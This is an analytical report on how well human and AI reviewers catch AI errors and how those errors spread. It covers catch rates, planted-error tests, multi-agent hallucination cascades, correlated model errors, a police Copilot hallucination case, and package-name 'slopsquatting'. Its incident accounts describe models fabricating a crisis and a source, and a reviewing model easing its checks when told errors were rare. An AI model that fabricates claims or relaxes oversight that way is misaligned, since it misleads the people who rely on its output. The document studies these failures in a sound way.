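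Chanda's and Rosbach's participants also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas in ordinary work the AI's draft often comes first. Going by Xu's finding, seeing the draft first would make people more deferential than they were in those two studies. Evidence from practice is more limited. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from automated readings of heart tracings. That would be a catch rate of about 75 percent for a familiar tool and a familiar kind of mistake.

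### Whether assistance helps on balance

People often do much better with AI assistance than alone. Dermatology physicians gave 215 wrong answers alone and 128 with CORA. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models outperformed unaided clinicians on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied and publication bias remained a substantial risk. It also describes a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But in an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

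Relying too little on AI also causes errors. Dermatology physicians changed 17 right answers to wrong ones by accepting bad advice, but left 61 wrong answers uncorrected by rejecting good advice. Cadets and members of the public in *What is Human in Judgment?* also rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and a capable tool brought no measurable improvement. Telling reviewers to distrust AI could therefore increase errors.

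The dermatology figures give a rough estimate of the error rate at which CORA's assistance stops helping physicians. On balance, physicians gained about 16 correct answers for every 100 decisions in which CORA was right and lost about 18 for every 100 in which it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, gains and losses would cancel out when CORA was wrong about 47 percent of the time. Its actual error rate in the study was 12.5 percent. The trial in Pakistan put errors into half its cases, which is useful for observing how people respond to errors but is close to the rate at which even a generally helpful system would stop helping.

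This calculation counts every answer equally. If the errors that assistance introduces do much more harm than the errors it corrects would have done, assistance can do net harm at a far lower error rate.

The best-known evidence against combining people and AI uses a stricter standard. In a meta-analysis whose abstract The Living Library reprints, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39). A combination can fail that test and still do much better than the unaided person. CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions, the physicians with CORA in 82.6 percent and the physicians alone in 70.8 percent. Vaccaro's method would count this as a loss because the physicians with CORA did worse than CORA alone, even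 though a hospital that now relies on unaided physicians would see an improvement.

The losses occurred in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI was better than the person. Combinations did better at creating content and, as MIT Sloan reports, at tasks where people outperformed the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most people had used a capable language model, but the dermatology study shows the same ordering with a newer one. People seem to have something to add, because *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments reliably beat either alone. Some of that benefit evidently disappears when a person sees the AI's answer and must decide how far to trust it.

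Not every deployment shows signs of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where researchers could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the notes might also be similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, and comparing them did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians stopped.

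### Do reviewers relax as errors become rarer?

When a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers can become less effective at catching them, so just as many errors may get through. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors reaching reviewers | 200 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 65% | 30% |
| Errors stopped | 130 | 30 |
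| Residual errors | 70 | 70 |

The new model makes 100 errors instead of 200, but its reviewers miss 70 percent of them instead of 35 percent, so 70 still get through. If the new model made fewer than 70 errors, fewer would get through than before even if the reviewers stopped none of them.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides the most direct evidence that people relax when an AI is good. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. According to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the lower-quality AI put in more effort, spent more time on the résumés and assessed them more accurately than those with the better AI. The loss of attention therefore more than offset the improvement in the AI. This was a single experiment on one task, in which careful reading could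 add a lot.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images and knew how common those cells were. The rarer the cancerous cells, the larger the share that students missed. When only 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51 percent of them. Majority votes of seven students did no better, because when each person is more likely than not to miss something, most of the group will usually miss it too. A reviewer looking for a few false claims among many true ones has a similar task, although the students were not reviewing AI output.

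A reviewer's beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model checked another's drafts of company briefs and could look up the original figures. The reviewing model checked more when told that errors were more common. When it was told the rate was 3 percent but the true rate was 30 percent, it made 7.2 fewer lookups than when it knew the true rate, and it let through 22.5 percent of the errors instead of none. The test did not measure human reviewers, but it is a reason to be careful about telling them a supplier's headline accuracy figure.

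Reviewers who stay just as careful may also miss a larger share of errors because the remaining ones are harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of similar faces. Nine of the 12 pairs each person saw were false matches, meaning that an algorithm at some security setting would wrongly accept them as the same person. People missed 8.5 percent of the false matches that only a lenient setting lets through, and 21 percent of those that also pass a strict one. Because false matches were common and people did not see the algorithm's verdict, the difference can't be explained by errors being rare or by people deferring to the algorithm.

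Still, far fewer errors get past reviewers under the strict setting. In a million comparisons of different people, the lenient setting produces about 1,000 false matches and the strict one about 10. At the miss rates in the study, reviewers would miss roughly 90 under the lenient setting and two or three under the strict one, because the machine's errors fell a hundredfold while the reviewers' miss rate rose only two and a half times.

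People probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer and harder to spot, but the evidence is weaker on how much smaller. Large improvements in the model should still reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, but small ones may not. None of these experiments measured catch rates at error rates as low as 1 or 2 percent. In the emissions experiment, four of the last seven figures were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers in ordinary work see errors much less often and may catch a smaller share of them.

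### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organization can measure its own catch rate by placing known errors in the stream of work that reviewers check.

1. Collect real errors that the model has made on this kind of work, and sort them by type and cost. Invented errors tend to be too obvious.
2. Put them into ordinary outputs in the usual format, and mix these at random with the day's work. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but not which items are tests.
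3. Keep a separate list of the planted errors and withdraw every one before anyone can act on it, including those that pass review.
4. Record the share that reviewers stop, separately for each type of error. Also record how many sound outputs they reject.
5. Run the test under the normal workload, with the reviewers who normally do the job.

If reviewers stop 65 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is about 55 to 74 percent. At those rates, between 53 and 89 of the older model's 200 errors would get past review. Planting more errors narrows the range but also changes the conditions of the test. Adding 100 errors to a stream of 10,000 outputs that already contains 200 raises the share of errors from 2 to 3 percent.

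In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labeled medical images for prizes on a platform. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Of the other images, 20 percent always showed cancerous cells. When 20 percent of the test items were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A frequent test with feedback can therefore make reviewers more alert than they would be without it, and the measured catch rate may not last once the test ends.

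The choice of planted errors can distort the result even more. Suppose an organization plants only wrong digits and measures a catch rate of 82 percent, as in the emissions experiment. It would expect 36 of 200 errors to get through. If the model's real errors are mostly violations of a definition, with a catch rate of 31 percent, 138 will get through. Results may not apply to a new model either. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' miss rates varied almost twofold among four face recognition algorithms of comparable accuracy.

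Planting false statements does not test whether reviewers notice omissions, so the organization also has to remove something important from a correct output, such as an allergy from a patient summary.

Reviewers can also achieve a high catch rate by rejecting too many sound outputs. The participants in the face study recognized only 67 percent of the true matches. In the example with the older model, reviewers who wrongly rejected just 5 percent of the 9,800 sound outputs would reject 490 of them along with the 130 errors they stopped. Nearly four out of five rejections would be mistaken, and colleagues might soon start to ignore the reviewers' rejections.

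Finally, people can only plant the kinds of errors they know about. To find others, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs that passed review, as when measuring the model's error rate. This estimates the residual error rate directly, but it takes many checks. With 70 errors among nearly 10,000 released outputs, a sample of 300 would contain only about two.

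## Tracing an error from one step to the next

An error that reviewers miss goes to whoever uses the output next. That user may copy the output into another document, give it to another model or act on it. Each step can remove the error, repeat it or make it look better supported than it is. An assessor can't estimate harm from a residual error rate without knowing where the outputs go.

### Mapping the process

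A map works best when it follows one kind of claim, such as "this payment is due." The easiest place to start is the action that would be hardest to undo. From there the assessor works backward, asking what the person or program taking that action relied on and where that came from, until the trail reaches original evidence. The map should include:

- every producer and user of the claim, including software that only reformats or stores it
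- every handoff, and exactly what crosses it (the whole answer, a summary, a score or one field in a form)
- every check, what it compares the claim with, and what happens to a claim that fails
- every place where the claim stays available for later reuse
- every action that people cannot easily reverse, and the last check before it

Tracing real outputs is safer than relying on documentation, which may list checks that do not work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures in an AI assistant that Wu built and runs. In that system, 67 automatic checks had been running empty code for months, so they always passed. Wu discovered this only when a new check failed to report a fault that Wu had planted. Planted errors are also useful for testing human reviewers.

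The longest-lasting failures in Wu's system arose in the connections between simple parts rather than inside complicated ones. Wu wrote, tested and deployed one daily job that never ran because nobody had added the line that scheduled it. A map of only the components would have shown the job as a working part.

### What a handoff loses

A model's output often comes with some indication of how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an uncertainty signal and surveys what happens to it at three levels. Inside the model, the signal may be the probability of each chunk of text. Between components of a system, it may be a score that software uses to decide whether to search again or ask a person. Among people and organizations, it may be a written warning or an entry in an audit record.

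When a signal passes from one level or component to the next, its meaning can change even if the number stays the same. For example, a later step may use a score for how well a draft agrees with retrieved passages as if it measured whether the draft is correct. Xia and colleagues consider such changes of meaning as important as badly estimated numbers.

In the main example, an employee asks an AI assistant whether the travel budget policy allows a contractor to have a laptop as an exception. The assistant finds passages about spending limits for employees but very little about contractors. The system records the poor coverage, and if support for the answer remains weak, it warns the employee that the policy seems incomplete on this point and recommends human review.

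With a few small changes to the design, that warning would never appear. Suppose the draft makes four claims about employees and one about contractors, and the model is 95 percent confident in each of the first four but only 40 percent confident in the last. The average is 84 percent, above the system's threshold of 80, so the draft goes to a second model that looks for contradictions with the retrieved passages. The second model finds none, since the passages hardly mention contractors.

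| Handoff | What the next user receives | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Model to software | "Confidence 84%" | Which claim was doubtful |
| Second model to employee | "Consistent with policy" | The poor coverage of contractors |
| Employee to finance office | "Permitted" on an approval form | The AI's role and the passages it used |
| Finance office to supplier | A purchase order | The reason for the approval |

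Each step is reasonable by itself, and nobody removed a warning on purpose. By the time the form reaches the finance office, it looks the same as one based on a clear rule.

Xia and colleagues argue that governance cannot restore a signal that a system lost between its components. An auditor could still find the gap by rereading the policy, but nothing on the form would give them a reason to. The paper is a survey with a conceptual framework, so it does not measure how often warnings disappear. It cites research in which people relied less excessively on answers that were worded with hedges, which suggests that losing the hedge can increase overreliance.

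Wu's assistant lost information in much the same way. An evening summary failed on two consecutive days because one AI provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply gave the reason, but three programs in a row each passed on less of it. The message that finally reached a person, "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway," at least showed that something had gone wrong.

### From error log to news story

In four of Wu's 22 incidents, the system turned a fault into a plausible report. The clearest example is a nightly job that searched about 290 stored notes for common themes.

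1. A malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a model, and the server rejected it with an error message.
2. The program wrote that message to the channel that also carried its results.
3. The next program therefore stored the error message as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. Another model, looking for themes in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis." (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
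5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

The error messages were accurate, but they were in the wrong place, and the model made up a crisis to explain them. This error combines a wrong input with a hallucination. Better output checking might have caught it, but the most effective repair was to send error messages to a separate channel, which took one code change.

Old alerts can have the same effect. The assistant saved a system warning in its chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert. It then told the user to change a security setting on the computer. Weeks later, that kind of change turned out to be relevant to a different problem, but Wu points out that the advice was still a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it.

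Even true information can mislead a model if it isn't labeled. In one job, the model received a list of the day's research papers as background. It inferred that the user's own project had been publicly released, then announced the release and cited a source it had invented.

Wu separates the causes of each failure into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. In the false crisis, the malformed character was the trigger and the shared channel was the amplifier, which here means a design flaw that spreads a fault, whether or not the number of errors grows. A concealer keeps people from noticing the failure. One example is a status file that always records success. Fixing only the trigger achieves little, because another malformed character will always appear. The amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and the designer controls them.

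The failures in the study stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people found about 70 percent of them by reading the assistant's output. In the 60-day case, some diagnostic tools had no permission to inspect the disk, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. A process map should therefore distinguish checks that found no problem from checks that could not inspect their target.

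These figures come from one system with one unusually attentive user, so they don't indicate how common such failures are elsewhere. The sample leaves out faults that automatic tests caught in time, which makes the tests look worse than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu classified the incidents with Anthropic's model Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The account of the mechanism is more convincing than the percentages, because each step has a specific technical cause and Wu has published the full incident reports.

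### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on public events, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. A police report to the group mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that someone in West Midlands Police attributed the claim to Microsoft Copilot, an AI search tool, and called it "an AI hallucination."

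The dates do not support the simple account that an AI invented a match and the authorities banned the fans because of it. The table combines Cooke's letter with *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee's report on its parliamentary inquiry.

| October 2025 | Event | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A police commander writes to the group's chair to justify excluding away fans | Some claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam came from an AI search |
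| 16 | Police brief the group orally, and it decides on the ban | The briefing does not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 | The group reconsiders, using a longer written report from the police | The report contains the invented match and false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from AI |

The match first appeared in the written report, eight days after the group had decided on the ban. The group upheld its recommendation on October 24, according to the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and the match was in the material it had at that meeting. Even then the match may not have mattered much, because the sentence about it gave only the date and opponent of a supposed earlier visit to the UK and did not allege any violence. Cooke lists it among eight inaccuracies and does not say that it changed the outcome.

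IOPC (2026), an update from the police conduct watchdog, seems to contradict this order of events. It describes the October 24 briefing as having "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans." That can be true of the decision to keep the ban, but not of the original decision.

The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam are a more plausible cause. Maccabi Tel Aviv had played Ajax there in November 2024. According to a police review quoted by the Home Affairs Committee, the police assessment of the disorder around that match was the "tipping point" for the ban. Some of the false claims were in the October 10 letter, which came before the decision. Cooke writes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation, even though the oral briefing left them out.

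But the police had other reasons for their recommendation. They had changed their position on away fans after talking to Dutch officers on October 1 and reading official Dutch reports, and they had real intelligence about tension in Birmingham. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports existing beliefs, influenced the recommendation. On this evidence, AI errors probably strengthened a case that officers were already making, but nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without those errors.

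People also distorted the evidence without any known help from AI. Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. Police records in Birmingham put the number at about 2,000, and the report of October 24 put it at 5,000. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption." The Dutch commanders said the 5,000 officers they had mentioned were for a match in Paris.

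A claim about a canal changed even more. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter ended up in the water, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The letter of October 10 stated that "people were thrown into the river," and two weeks later the report reversed the roles, accusing Maccabi fans of throwing in innocent members of the public. The committee's account does not make clear which of these changes, if any, came from Copilot.

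Requests for better evidence seem to have made matters worse. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale on October 9 and received the letter a day later. After public criticism of the ban, the chair asked for a written report, which contained more false claims. Asking people to justify a conclusion gives them a reason to look for support, and an AI search tool can supply it in seconds. Such a request works as a check only if somebody verifies the answer. Some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it.

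It took a long time to establish where the claim came from. The chief constable told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping," and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected his account on January 12, 80 days after the group had met to consider the report. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that the chief constable had not known about it when he testified. As of August 2026, the IOPC was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

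The force suspended its use of Copilot, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. This removes one source of false claims but would not have stopped officers from exaggerating what the Dutch police had told them. The inspectorate's final report also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). With a declaration, readers would at least have known which sentences to check first.

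### How many copies one error leaves

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of whether an error will die out as people reuse it. Suppose that people or machines reuse each copy of a false claim *m* times on average, and that each reuse stops it with probability *c*. Each copy then leads to an average of

*R* = *m*(1 − *c*)

new copies. The original produces *R* copies, those produce *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is

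1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The table uses *m* = 3. The last column assumes exactly three independent reuses.

| Catch rate at each reuse | *R* | Expected copies, counting the first | Chance that the first is never copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 50% | 1.5 | Unlimited growth | 13% |

Lowering the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent quadruples the expected number of copies because it brings *R* close to 1. Errors die out on average only if *c* is above 1 − 1/*m*, which is about 67 percent for three reuses.

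The number of copies an error leaves can differ greatly from the average. At a catch rate of 70 percent, a third of errors leave no copies, so a few must leave far more than ten. Even at 50 percent, about 24 percent of errors eventually die out by chance. An organization could see several false claims disappear harmlessly and still have a process that lets the next one spread widely.

The formula assumes that *m* and *c* are the same for every copy, that there are always new users, and that nobody recalls old copies. Real processes often break these assumptions:

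- Growth stops when the claim runs out of users. With *R* = 1.5 and only four rounds of reuse, the expected total is about 13 copies.
- The catch rate may fall as a claim moves into more official documents or appears in several places. In that case, *R* can start below 1 and rise above it.
- Some errors are harder to catch than others. With three reuses, the catch rates from the emissions experiment (82 and 31 percent) would give an *R* of 0.54 for wrong digits and 2.07 for broken definitions, so one kind of error would die out while the other spread.

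The catch rate is also uncertain. In the earlier example with 100 planted errors, it could be anywhere from 55 to 74 percent. With three reuses (*m* = 3), that puts *R* between 0.78 and 1.35, so the test would not show whether errors die out. It may be easier to reduce *m*. Halving it to 1.5 would bring *R* below 1 at any catch rate above a third.

Nor does the number of copies measure harm, as the single false report about the Chinese ship showed.

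### Do errors always compound?

Experiments with AI agents, models that each carry out part of a task and pass on the results, show that later steps can repair some earlier errors. The common argument that long chains of AI steps must fail leaves out these repairs. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, ten steps in a row are all right only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The final result is right that rarely only if one wrong step spoils everything and no later step repairs it.

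In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The last score is 64 percent of the first, or a factor of about 0.8 per handoff, so these chains damped hallucinations by the usual definition.

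Over the same steps, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Accuracy and unsupported claims can fall together if later agents remove correct material along with the unsupported claims. Suppose a complete answer would contain eight facts. The first agent gives six of them and adds four unsupported claims. The last agent gives five and adds one. The share of unsupported claims has fallen from 40 to 17 percent, but the answer contains one fewer fact. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe a trade-off between suppressing hallucinations and preserving facts.

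The scoring method may also explain part of the difference. One component measures how similar each claim is to a set of reference facts and adds a penalty based on how closely the claim resembles known kinds of hallucination. A sentence with the wrong year can be very similar to the true sentence, so an agent could introduce a factual error without raising the score much. The penalty also never falls to zero, so if the two parts have equal weight, a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly and is unrelated to any known hallucination still scores 0.25. A score of 0.422 therefore does not mean that 42 percent of the claims were false.

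The other component is a language model's judgment, which gets more weight when the reference facts offer less support for a claim. An independent judgment would be most valuable for those claims, but the model may make the same mistakes as the models it judges. It may also rate a third draft more favorably because its wording is smoother. The score falls enough to count against the idea that every handoff adds errors, but human graders working from sources would have given a firmer estimate of the size of the drop.

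Errors can grow when agents talk to one another. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) gave 1,317 questions to groups of six agents, which exchanged answers over five rounds. Without special protection, hallucinations grew by a factor of 1.34, and the study's reproduction number, which plays the same role as *R*, was 1.08.

Growth depended on how the agents were connected. It was strongest in "scale-free" networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few, with a growth factor of 1.45 and a reproduction number of 1.21. A well-connected agent has a high *m* because it passes each claim to many others, so a single mistake by that agent can reach most of the group.

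Jamshidi's model of how claims spread suggests why groups can do worse than chains. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source is confident and influential, and less likely if the claim disagrees with its own answer. The formula does not include whether the claim is true. After a few rounds, an agent may see the same false claim from several neighbors and treat their agreement as confirmation, even though they all got it from one source. In a chain, each agent mainly revises earlier drafts, so fewer sources appear to confirm the claim.

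This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments do not test it separately from other possible causes. They used different questions and scores, so the gap between 0.64 and 1.34 may not come entirely from the arrangement. They also share a lead author, and other groups would need to repeat the comparison. The differences among networks within the second study are better evidence that connections matter.

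Jamshidi also tested a defense that checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them. It reduced the share of hallucinated claims from 11.8 to 7.2 percent and the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. Even with the defense, hallucinations grew by a factor of 1.08. A reproduction number below 1 means that an error eventually dies out, but it can still be copied before then. By the formula above, an error with *R* = 0.81 would produce about five copies, counting the original, if the exchange went on long enough.

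## Testing whether many users will fail together

The reproduction number applies to errors that users pass to one another, but shared errors can also appear in many places when users have no contact. An organization that measures only its own error rate will not notice that the same errors are appearing elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 organizations face the same series of decisions, such as whether a new rule covers a certain kind of payment, and each organization gets 1 in 100 wrong. On average, 10 organizations will get each decision wrong, whether or not their errors are connected.

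| | Independent errors | Perfectly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per decision | 10 | 10 |
| Usual range | 4 to 16 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Decisions with no failure | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Decisions with more than 50 failures | Practically none | 1 in 100 |

The difference matters when organizations can stand in for one another. A customer can go to another bank if 10 wrongly refuse her, but not if all 1,000 do. Shared errors may be easier to fix, since one correction to the model may fix them all. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and when errors are perfectly shared, there is a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 decisions will pass without a failure at any bank.

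### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, yet when both use it, both end up with worse hires than if neither had.

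A simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One applicant is outstanding, and the rest are weaker but equal to one another. A firm's own evaluators overlook the outstanding applicant 40 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 20 percent of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring that applicant.

| | Competitor uses own evaluators | Competitor uses the algorithm |
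|---|---|---|
| Firm uses own evaluators | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and their chances fall from 42 to 40 percent. With separate evaluators, the second firm often finds the applicant when the first overlooks her, so both miss her only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 20 percent when they share the algorithm. Adopting the same algorithm therefore hurts the firms only when it is somewhat better than people, since one that overlooked her less than 16 percent of the time would leave both better off.

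The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Overall welfare can hide what happens to individual applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market using real résumés and 20 language models. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any firm.

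In a second simulation, where each firm could fill one job, firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used the same model than when they used different ones, as the theory predicts. But they did best with the latest models from several companies. Although these models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity.

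### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also analyzed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
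| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. The best models from two different vendors may therefore make less independent errors than a buyer would expect.

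Later studies found similar agreement on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough estimates of quantities. They tended to err on the same items in the same direction, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

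The main objection to such figures is that some questions are harder than others. Two models might take a test of 100 questions, 20 of them hard. If both answer every easy question correctly and each independently misses half of the hard ones, each is wrong on 10 questions, and both are wrong on about five. If errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on only about one. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, even though the models have only the test in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyzed HELM and Hugging Face data with a statistical model that accounts for difficulty, and its estimates of monoculture shrank considerably or even reversed.

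An error that models share does users the same damage whether it comes from the difficulty of the case or from the models' training data, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the case is hard, switching vendors won't help much, and people may fail on it too. If the cause is common training, a person or a different kind of tool could catch what the models miss.

Choosing less similar models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared model pairs of equal capability and found that the more diverse pairs gave the same wrong answer less often, but the association was weak, with correlations of −0.10 to −0.14.

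### Why extra checkers add so little

Suppose five checkers each fail in 10 percent of cases. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose 30 percent of each checker's failures come from a shared cause, such as a false entry in a database that all of them consult. That cause alone makes all five fail together in 3 percent of cases.

| Checkers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
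|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0002% |

With the shared cause, all five checkers fail together 3,000 times as often as you would expect from multiplying their individual failure rates. Checkers after the second add almost nothing, and halving how often the shared cause occurs would help far more than hiring ten more checkers.

The assumed 30 percent is realistic for language models. For two checkers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their failures,

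chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The shared cause in the example corresponds to a ρ of 0.28 at failure rates of 10 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models judging the same claims and found average correlations of 0.25 in their text answers and 0.28 in classifiers that read their internal activations.

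With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. The formula also depends on accuracy, so a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. An organization choosing a second model should therefore compare how often each candidate fails together with the first, rather than rely on a different brand name.

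Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a larger group fails together. Three checkers that each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two, can all fail together in a quarter of cases or in none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends counting joint failures directly. On 5.2 percent of the problems in the mathematics test MATH-500, every model tested was wrong. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right.

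A majority vote may be wrong even when one model is right. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions about Colombian law, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. Agents that discuss their answers before voting can become even less independent, since they may persuade one another.

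### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they install by name from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7 percent did not exist. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent.

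A randomly invented package name does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer notices within seconds. But if models invent the same name repeatedly, an attacker has time to predict it and register malicious code under it. Anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker does this, the installation succeeds, so the programmer sees no error, and checking that the package exists gives false reassurance. The attacker needs no access to the model or the victims, and one registration can reach everyone whose model invents that name. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting."

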